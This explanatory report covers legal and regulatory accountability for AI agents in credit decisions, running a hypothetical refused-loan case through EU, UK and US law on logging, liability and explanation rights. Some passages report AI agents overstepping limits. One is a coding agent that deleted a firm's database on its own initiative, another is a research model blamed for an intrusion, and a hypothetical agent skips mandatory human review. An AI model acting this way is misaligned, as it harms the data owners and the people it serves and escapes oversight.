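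Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap. In October, Reuters reported that the three agencies were asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether people remain involved in key decisions, how a bank can shut an agent down, and whether it can track and audit what agents decide (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The questions are mostly about whether a bank could produce evidence if it had to, and they don't require it to do so for any particular decision.

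In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for examiners on AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions and fraud detection, and one of its 16 components is documentation and auditability. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions control tests, and records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. In *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to look harder at real-time credit decisions and at systems that release fraud holds. The OCC says a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text.

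The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It doesn't apply to online lenders that the OCC doesn't supervise. The FDIC is still consulting on how its technology examinations should distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experimentation. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged all three agencies to withdraw policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers. If those limits remain, examiners who find poor records may be able to do less about them.

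### Purposes without fields

A lender could follow all of these rules and still be unable to answer the supervisor's questions. Article 12 gives three purposes for logs but does not list the facts a credit agent's log must contain. A lender whose log omits the policy version could argue that the log still serves all three purposes. An opinion piece in American Banker (2026) similarly criticizes SR 26-2 for leaving bankers to work out how to treat agents.

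The usual objection to a fixed list of what regulators can demand is that it would soon be out of date. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) reports that US regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing so fast, but argues that banks must face the risks anyway. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC calls its framework a "living document". The objection has some merit, since a list written in 2021 for credit-scoring models would have included the input data and the score, but probably not the authority under which one agent passed a task to another.

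But the reply works only for technical details. The policy in force, the person who granted the authority to refuse loans, and the name of any reviewer would have belonged in a loan officer's file fifty years ago. The AI Act already specifies log fields for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Article 12 requires the log to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A similarly short list for credit decisions would rarely need updating, and it would prevent the gap in this lender's log.

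Technical standards are a better place for the details that do change, because standards bodies can revise them without amending a law. Two relevant drafts are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European one that covers logging and human oversight. Neither was finished when Help Net Security reviewed them in spring 2026. The European draft could matter more legally. If the Commission publishes a reference to the final version in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. Until then, a lender has to decide what to log based on the questions it expects to be asked.

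### The supervisor's question about the loan

For the refused loan, the supervisor asks whether the policy in force required a person to review a flagged case. If the refusal happened in December 2026, the supervisor cannot yet use Article 21 to obtain the log and must rely on its powers under financial law. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive helps because it requires lenders to document their procedures for assessing creditworthiness.

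Because the lender's log omits the policy version, the supervisor has to look for it in dated copies of the lending policy or the minutes of the meeting that approved it. Suppose the lender's managers made review mandatory from the 3rd of the month, the agent refused the loan without one on the 5th, and engineers gave the agent the new policy only on the 9th. The delay explains how the breach happened, but the refusal still broke the policy because review had been mandatory since the 3rd.

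If the lender overwrote the old policy file and kept no record of when the change took effect, the supervisor may be able to penalise the lender for poor records, but cannot establish that this refusal broke the policy.

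## What courts ask and how records count as proof

A civil court has to decide who wins even when the evidence doesn't show whether a refusal broke the lender's policy, whereas a supervisor can leave that question open. The court relies on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which party must prove a fact and loses if nobody can. The burden usually falls on the person who sues, although the companies being sued hold most of the records.

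### What the claimant has to prove

In England and the United States, a claimant normally has to show that each necessary fact is more likely true than not. Courts in many other European countries require a higher probability. When an AI agent has caused harm, these are roughly the questions a court would ask and the records it would use to answer them.

| Question | Record that would help prove it | Who usually holds it |
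|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Tool calls with their inputs and outputs; messages the person received | Deployer; the person has the messages |
| Who owed a duty? | Contracts; records of who started the agent and gave it access | Deployer and provider |
| Did the company take care? | Tests before launch, earlier complaints, decisions about safeguards | Deployer and provider |
| Was the product defective? | Version history, safety tests, reports of known faults | Provider |
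| Did that cause the harm? | Saved inputs and model version; proof of the loss | Deployer and provider; claimant for the loss |

What a claimant must prove depends on the standard of liability. In a negligence case, the company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, so minutes showing that managers knew about false fraud flags could decide the outcome. Under strict liability for products, the same minutes matter much less, because even a careful company is liable for a defect. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Axios describes the choice between these standards as a core dispute about agents.

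To establish causation, the court has to work out what would have happened without the alleged cause. An expert could take the saved inputs for the refused loan, remove the fraud flag and run the same version of the agent again. A language model can respond differently to identical inputs, so a single rerun proves little. But if the agent approved the loan in 90 of 100 runs without the flag and in 2 of 100 with it, the flag probably caused the refusal. Nobody can run this test if the lender didn't save the inputs or the provider has withdrawn the model.

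### Evidence in three cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt had a screenshot in which the chatbot said customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts that Air Canada argued the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, and that the tribunal rejected this. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The screenshot was enough because the dispute was about what the chatbot had told a customer, but a screenshot would not be enough to show why an agent had refused a loan.

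In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applicants, discriminated against him. Workday was not his prospective employer, so the court first had to decide whether the company could be liable. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Mobley could not examine the software, but he could point to a rejection that arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The timing of a rejection can help a claimant start a case, but proving discrimination will take records of how the software treated applicants.

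The most important 2026 ruling on an agent's actions came on 4 August in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for users. Amazon had told the company to keep its agents off the site, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In March a judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in what was, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, the first federal appeals court ruling on agents' access to online platforms.

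The court had to decide who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and its answer depended on the route the data took. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the agent's help. The result might have been different if the agent had contacted Amazon directly from Perplexity's servers.

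The ruling is narrow. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", but refused to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The decision concerned a temporary ban, so the case continues. In September the appeals court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

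Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot, but Perplexity was not responsible for its agent on this one point. The results are compatible because the airline was using the chatbot to serve its customers, while Perplexity's customers were using the agent for themselves. A court will therefore ask who started an agent, whose account it used and whose computers it ran on. The lender would struggle to argue that anyone else was using its loan agent.

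### Disclosure and the burden of proof in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes it easier for injured people to get evidence and to win their cases even when some of it is missing. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, and a manufacturer cannot exclude it by contract.

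The European Union directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) rule out liability for pure economic loss or discrimination alone. The loan applicant therefore can't use the directive, but someone whose agent deleted the family photos might be able to.

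Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Under the recitals, disclosure can include new documents compiled from evidence the defendant already has, so a defendant may have to turn raw logs into a readable account. The defendant can ask for evidence from the claimant too.

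Under Article 10, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the claimant shows that the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

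### How a missing log can decide a case

Suppose a person asks an agent on a home computer to clear out temporary files and later finds that ten years of family photos are gone, with no backup. The agent's provider says the person must have deleted them. The claimant has a screenshot of the request and an old list of the files. A log of the agent's commands would probably settle the dispute by showing whether the agent deleted the photos.

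If the provider has the log and refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it has withheld the best evidence on the point. The claimant could win without anyone outside the company seeing the log.

The outcome is less clear if the provider never kept a log. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the provider can argue that it has withheld nothing. The recitals treat a product that lacks legally required logging as a breach of mandatory safety rules, which leads to a presumption of defect. But the AI Act's logging duties cover high-risk systems, and an agent that tidies files is unlikely to be one. Even for a high-risk system, the missing log would not itself have caused the loss of the photos, so the claimant would still have to connect that loss to the agent.

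The claimant's best remaining argument is that proof is excessively difficult and that the agent probably deleted the photos, since they vanished minutes after the request. If the court accepts this, the provider has no log to rebut it. Recording nothing seems unwise for a company whose agent usually works well, even if no law requires a log and the company thinks it safer not to keep one, because it would lose evidence that could clear it as well as evidence against it.

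The time limits for suing make this problem worse. A claimant generally has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. A provider that keeps its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum may have none to show a court two years later. It also needs to keep records of software updates, because a manufacturer that controls the updates cannot escape liability by proving that an update introduced the defect after release.

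### Which countries are ready

Member states have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany has since finished, publishing its law on 27 October. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline.

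Some countries will almost certainly be late in putting the directive into national law. Courts there would have to start from their existing law, because a claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. They should interpret that law in line with the directive where they can, but this may not be enough to create a new presumption.

National rules on disclosure will also differ. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers and the authorities that supervise the market. This could help when an agent's provider has a record of only its own side of an exchange with another company's agent. An opinion piece in Observer warns that when several companies' agents interact, each company may hold a log that clears it while nobody has a record of what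 passed between them. But a third party in Germany can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court doesn't presume a defect if the third party discloses nothing.

The United Kingdom is further behind. In October the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that a final report is expected late that year.

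### When a court will trust a machine's record

A party that obtains a log still has to persuade the court to admit it as evidence and rely on it. US federal courts admit computer records if a party shows that the system produces accurate results. This test works well enough for an entry showing that an agent called a database at 14:03, but less well for a conclusion such as "these payslips are forged", which resembles an expert witness's opinion.

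If a human document examiner gave that opinion, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 would require the court to check that the examiner had enough data and had applied reliable methods properly. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

If the lender offers the fraud flag as proof that the payslips were forged, the rule would require it to show that the checker's method was reliable and worked properly on these payslips. If the lender only wants to show what information its agent had when it refused the loan, the flag's accuracy doesn't matter, and the ordinary rules for computer records would be enough.

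Critics worry that the proposed Rule 707 would encourage parties to offer machine conclusions without a witness whom the other side can question. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force and, on the normal timetable, could not take effect before December 2027.

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Prosecutors once had to prove that a computer was reliable before they could use its records, but Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously doubts a record, but it is unfair to a defendant who has good reason to doubt one and no access to the evidence of a fault.

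From 1999 the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, mainly for theft and false accounting, because its Horizon accounting system showed shortfalls, many of which were not real. The branch managers struggled to prove that the figures were wrong because Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the records of its faults. In 2019, in a civil claim brought by hundreds of branch managers, the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could alter those accounts remotely. Fujitsu's internal log of known errors was important evidence. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed the remaining convictions in bulk.

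In early 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption, so anyone relying on it in a current case should check whether the law has since changed. Either way, it is a weak basis for trusting agents, because the lender's software could run without error and accurately record a mistaken fraud flag. A court that wants to rely on such a record should ask for the system's known faults and find out who could have altered the log, which is easier if the log reveals tampering.

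### The AI Agent Accountability Act

US hacking law is difficult to apply when nobody told an agent to break in. Dickinson Wright notes that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional conduct, while the company running an agent may have no idea what the agent has done. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is suing OpenAI under a similar California law and argues that a company cannot avoid the consequences by saying that an AI did it. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face intrusion mainly to an internal research model, so it could not easily argue, as Perplexity did, that a customer was accessing the computers.

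On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Software cannot be reckless in the usual legal sense of ignoring a known risk, so presumably the operator must be. In an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley likewise wrote that users would be liable for deploying agents "in a reckless way". The most useful evidence would then be the access the operator gave the agent and any warnings the operator had ignored.

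Under the bill, a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Without the words "had reason to know", a developer could protect itself by never testing for the ability. Safety tests and reports of earlier incidents would be the obvious evidence, and the developer holds most of both. The bill provides for criminal as well as civil liability. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a patchy log might support an award of damages but not a conviction.

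The bill is not law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it on 18 November among proposals for the Congress that begins in January 2027. If the current Congress doesn't pass it first, the senators will have to reintroduce it. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. Even if the bill passed, it would not help the loan applicant, because it is about hacking.

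### The court's question about the loan

Lenders are generally free to turn people down, so the applicant can't win just by showing that the refusal was careless. The claim has to rest on a specific duty, perhaps under credit, data protection or discrimination law. If the court finds that the lender had a duty to take reasonable care over the accuracy of the information it relied on, it then has to ask whose system produced the false flag, on what grounds, and whether the lender could have known the flag was wrong.

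The lender's log shows that the flag came from the fraud-checking company's agent, but not why the agent raised it. The applicant could sue that company as well, or ask the court to order it to produce its records, though how easily depends on national procedure. Germany's new power over third parties is for product liability claims, so it wouldn't help here. If the company kept no record, the applicant could still prove the flag wrong by getting the employer to confirm the payslips. Proving that the company had been careless would be much harder, because even a good checker makes some mistakes.

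Even without the grounds, the court may be able to decide whether the lender could have known. If the lender had the checker's error rate and a rough idea of how many applications were fraudulent, it could have worked out, as in the earlier example, that about half the people it refused on a flag alone would be honest. Its complaint files would show whether applicants had already told it that honest people were being refused. A phone call to the employer might have cleared up this case in minutes.

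The lender could reply that it would have refused the loan anyway because of the applicant's credit history. If the lender's log includes the credit bureau's response, the court can test that claim. The applicant could therefore win against the lender without learning why the checker mistook genuine payslips for forgeries.

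## What people affected by a decision ask

Most people whom an agent turns down will never go to court. They want to know what happened soon enough to correct a mistake or apply somewhere else. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to some answers, and they don't have to show wrongdoing first. Its duties fall mainly on controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, which normally have a month to reply. The table lists the usual questions, with answers that would help the loan applicant.

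| Question | A useful answer about the loan | Main right under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Was a machine involved? | An agent refused your application and nobody reviewed it. | Articles 13 to 15 |
| What did it use about me? | Your form, your credit file and your payslips; copies attached. | Article 15 |
| Which factors counted? | A fraud flag on your payslips. Your credit history was good enough. | Article 15(1)(h) |
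| Would a different fact have changed the result? | Without the flag, we would have lent you the money. | Article 15(1)(h) |
| How can I contest it? | Send a letter from your employer to this person, who can reverse the refusal. | Article 22(3) |

### What an explanation has to contain

A reply can be long and accurate without explaining the decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examines what US law requires when people must explain their decisions. It defines an explanation as an understandable account of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. The explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases ended differently. If the lender refused this applicant but lent to a colleague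 on the same salary, the answer to the last question might be that one sent scanned payslips and the other sent the original files.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people generally owe an explanation only when their decision affected somebody else, someone could act on the discovery of an error, and there is some reason to suspect one. The last condition is hard for the loan applicant to meet, because the applicant knows the payslips are genuine but doesn't know that anyone doubted them, and the GDPR sensibly doesn't require it.

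An explanation of this kind doesn't require tracing the calculations inside a model, just as a loan officer's explanation doesn't require tracing signals through neurons. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, a tester can change only the applicant's race and see whether the result changes. This test is more reliable than asking the agent, whose stated reasons may not match what it did.

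As with any audit, such a test depends on what the lender recorded at the time. Those records may need to include sensitive facts such as ethnic origin. A system can infer these facts from other details even when they are left out of the data, and leaving them out makes the inference harder to detect.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues were optimistic partly because they expected AI systems to give the same output for the same input. Agents often don't, so the tester would again need many runs.

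### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people which facts would have had to be different, with everything else the same, for the result to change. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

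Ideally, a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Several counterfactuals may be more useful than one, because a person can't change their age but may be able to wait for a pay rise. Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They would require explanations for every automated decision, favourable or not, even if a person had some part in it.

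A true counterfactual can still mislead. Suppose the lender requires a monthly income of at least 2,500 euros and no fraud flag, and an applicant earns 2,300 euros and has a false flag. The lender could truthfully say that removing the flag alone would not change the result, and it could say the same about raising the income alone. To give a useful answer, it would have to consider both changes together.

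Agents add another difficulty, because changing one fact can change which tools an agent uses. An applicant earning 4,000 euros might have got the loan because the agent would not have checked the payslips. "With a higher income, you would have been approved" would then be true, but it would hide the false flag. A lender that offers a counterfactual should state whether it reran the whole process or only the final step. It should also mention any factor that the applicant could show to be wrong, even if another counterfactual involves a smaller change.

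### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the recitals is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a controller relies on contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

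The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held, in the second of two cases about credit scores, that the GDPR gives people a binding right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that it did not, and the regulation mentions a right to "an explanation" only in a recital.

The first case settled who has to answer to the person affected. A lender refused a woman a loan after a negative report from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, make the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Lenders almost always refused loans to people with low scores. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain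 the score, and the lender generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

By this reasoning, if the lender's agent refuses nearly everyone with a fraud flag, raising the flag is probably a decision too, even though the fraud-checking agent probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The applicant could then demand an explanation from the fraud-checking company, if it is a controller. If the company only processes payslips on the lender's instructions, the lender is accountable for both agents.

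The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), settled what counts as an answer. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. However complex the system is, the explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and clear about which of her data the company used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

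A lender therefore can't satisfy the law by sending the applicant a transcript of the agent's tool calls. But the lender still needs that transcript, or something close to it, to explain what the agent did in the applicant's case rather than how it usually works.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose its formula, the value it gave the woman for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. The CJEU did not order this. It held that if a company believes an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule excluding trade secrets from access. The company therefore cannot decide alone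 what to withhold, but the person may wait a long time for a ruling and never see the evidence behind it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as they based it on the system's output.

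Otherwise the right is fairly narrow. It covers only the high-risk uses in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Only the deployer has to provide an explanation, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. For the refused loan, it would add little to the GDPR. It would matter more if an employee had approved the refusal on the agent's advice.

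Like the Act's incident reports, Article 86 depends on the postponed high-risk classification, so applicants probably cannot use it until December 2027.

### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them put their case, reach a human, and contest the result. Strict limits remain on the use of sensitive data, such as health records. The new rules don't apply to decisions made before they took effect.

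People in the UK have kept most of their means of challenging a decision, but companies can now automate decisions more easily. A statutory system for handling data protection complaints followed on 19 June (Travers Smith, *UK's data protection reforms take effect*). The ICO consulted on draft guidance about the new rules until 29 May.

### Notices in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. This "adverse action notice" must give the main reasons or explain how to request them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough. The duty applies whether a person or an AI agent made the decision, so there is no need to settle whether it was solely automated.

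The reasons can be very short, however. A lender might be allowed to say only that it was "unable to verify income", without mentioning a fraud flag or explaining what would have changed the result. The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps a little. If a credit bureau's report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the information came from another outside source, the applicant has 60 days to ask what kind of information it was. A better notice would give reasons promptly, as American law requires, and include what would have changed the result, a form of explanation the CJEU accepts.

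California's privacy regulator has adopted broader rules for technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses must give people notice before using the technology, let them opt out in some cases, and explain on request how the technology reached a decision about them. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules may do little for loan applicants and are more likely to help rejected tenants and job applicants, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy.

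### What people get when they ask

People who have used these rights in Europe have mostly received poor answers. Between 2018 and 2021, customers of 26 home insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden asked about the automated decisions behind their premiums. Most insurers named some of the data they used, but they rarely explained how much each item affected the premium, and none gave a complete explanation. Some denied making an automated decision. A Finnish insurer called its price an offer, and a Polish one said its system only provided support.

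In Germany, 12 customers put similar questions to 11 household insurers in spring 2021. Ten replied, but only four gave some account of the data and the logic, and only one of those listed all its factors and their numerical weights. Another insurer said it had made no automated decision, which is a complete answer if true. Two customers of the same company sent identical requests and got different replies.

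Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, found the same problem more widely. They surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, 21 of which replied, and interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations. Respondents thought companies should provide most of the types of information the researchers listed, but companies rarely did, often citing trade secrets.

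All this research predates the 2025 ruling, so companies may answer better now. *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), from the privacy campaign group noyb, gives more recent figures, though for requests for access to personal data in general. It reviewed 121 requests connected with noyb's own cases since 2018. Only 16.5% received a satisfactory reply, 53.7% received an incomplete one, and almost 30% received none. The usual share of satisfactory replies is probably higher, because a group that brings complaints will collect bad answers. But many people who ask on their own would give up sooner than noyb's clients.

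The right of access may also weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting controllers refuse a request, or charge for it, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the requester is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection, Mondaq reports. The proposal, which is separate from the Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's duties, was still before the European Parliament and the Council in April 2026. If it passes in that form, a lender might try to refuse an applicant who wants the records for a lawsuit.

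### People who don't know that an agent acted

People can use these rights only if they know whom to ask. The GDPR requires controllers to tell people about significant automated decision-making, even when the data came from someone else. But an applicant who reads in a privacy notice that the lender "may use automated checks" would not learn that another company's agent had examined the payslips. They can find this out by asking the lender which companies received their data.

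The AI Act currently requires disclosure only to people who interact directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot. It doesn't require anyone to tell applicants when an agent reads their applications in the background. From December 2027, deployers will have to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

People who never dealt with the lender are in a weaker position. The partner who hoped to share the flat has no right of access if the lender holds no data about them. The employer whose payslips the checker treated as forged also has no such right if it is a company, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. Yet the employer may be the first to notice a pattern if several of its staff are refused loans.

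Sometimes the deployer doesn't realise that its system is making decisions. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers. Many described their tools as support for human decisions, but Inside Privacy reports that often no person was meaningfully involved. An employer that makes this mistake will tell rejected candidates, in good faith, that there was no automated decision to explain.

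### Steps that may not count as decisions

An agent can settle the outcome before it does anything that legally counts as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) raises this problem for lenders that automatically refuse anyone below a certain score, where it is hard to tell whether the lender or the credit agency decided. The SCHUFA ruling solves this if one step was decisive. It helps less if the result built up over several steps, such as when the agent chose a fraud check over a call to the employer, misread a blurred scan and didn't ask for a better copy. A court might find that none of these steps significantly affected the applicant on its own.

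If the agent then refuses the loan, the refusal is a decision, and the explanation must cover the procedure actually applied, which arguably includes every earlier step that influenced the result. But suppose the agent doubts the payslips and moves the application to a slow manual queue, and the landlord lets the flat to someone else. The lender could say it had decided nothing. Wiggin explains that the ICO's draft guidance gives "decision" a broad meaning, which would help in the UK, but the applicant would still have to show that the effect was significant and that no person was meaningfully involved.

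The better test would be whether the agent's work as a whole changed what happened to the person. This would cover the slow queue and remove the incentive to split a decision into steps too small to explain.

### The applicant's question about the loan

The applicant wants to know what the lender held against them and whether a correct reading of the payslips would have changed the outcome. The lender can answer the first question from its log, which includes the fraud flag. The lender should also send the applicant a copy of the payslips as the checker received them, since a missing page or a poor scan might explain the flag.

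The answer to the second part depends on both agents. The lender can rerun its own agent without the flag. If the agent still refuses the loan because of the credit history, disputing the flag won't get the applicant the loan. Only the fraud-checking company can test whether its agent would have raised a flag if it had read the payslips correctly, and only if the company kept the necessary records.

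The applicant may not have to wait for that test. Once the employer has confirmed the payslips, someone at the lender with authority to reverse the refusal can reconsider the application without the flag. The applicant should then ask the fraud-checking company to correct or erase the flag, in case the company shares it with the next lender.

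## What deployers ask, and decisions shared between companies

A lender can explain a fraud flag to an applicant only if the company that raised the flag explains it to the lender first. Many deployers have to answer to applicants, supervisors and courts for what their agents do, and to do that they have to question the companies that supplied the model, the agent or the tools. Deployers also benefit from the answers because they may recover their losses if a supplier was at fault.

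### Authority, fault and recurrence

After an agent causes harm, its deployer usually wants to know whether the agent stayed within its authority, whether the model, the configuration or a tool was at fault, and whether the harm could happen again.

A single incident can have several causes. In spring 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software firm, deleted the company's database while trying, on its own initiative, to fix a login problem. The law firm Wilk Auslander reports that PocketOS recovered its data from its cloud provider's backups and that the founder blamed "systemic failures". That explanation is plausible, because the model chose a destructive repair, the agent had enough access to carry it out, and the system holding the data accepted the command. A firm that only switched to a better model would leave the excessive access in place.

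A deployer can separate these faults with the kind of rerun that a court's expert might use, changing one part at a time.

| Possible fault | Test | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Run the same inputs on another model | The original model, which the provider may have withdrawn |
| Configuration | Change the instructions or permissions | Its own dated copies of both |
| Tool | Replace the tool's response with a correct one | The tool company's records, to learn why the response was wrong |

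In the refused loan case, the fraud checker was wrong about the payslips. If engineers gave the agent the new review policy six days late, as in the supervisor's scenario, the configuration was wrong too. The model may still have followed its instructions exactly.

To find out whether a fault can recur, the lender needs enough test runs to notice a failed fix. Suppose the agent skipped human review in 3% of flagged cases. Even if the fix did nothing, 20 test runs would have a 54% chance of showing no skipped review. With 100 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. The result holds only until somebody changes the model or the instructions. It would be safer to have the scaffold block any refusal that lacks a reviewer's approval, because engineers can test that check like ordinary software.

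### What the law lets a deployer demand

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and logs. Article 26 mostly lists deployers' own duties, which include following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it, and reporting serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. Neither article entitles a lender using such a system to an explanation of why it refused a particular loan.

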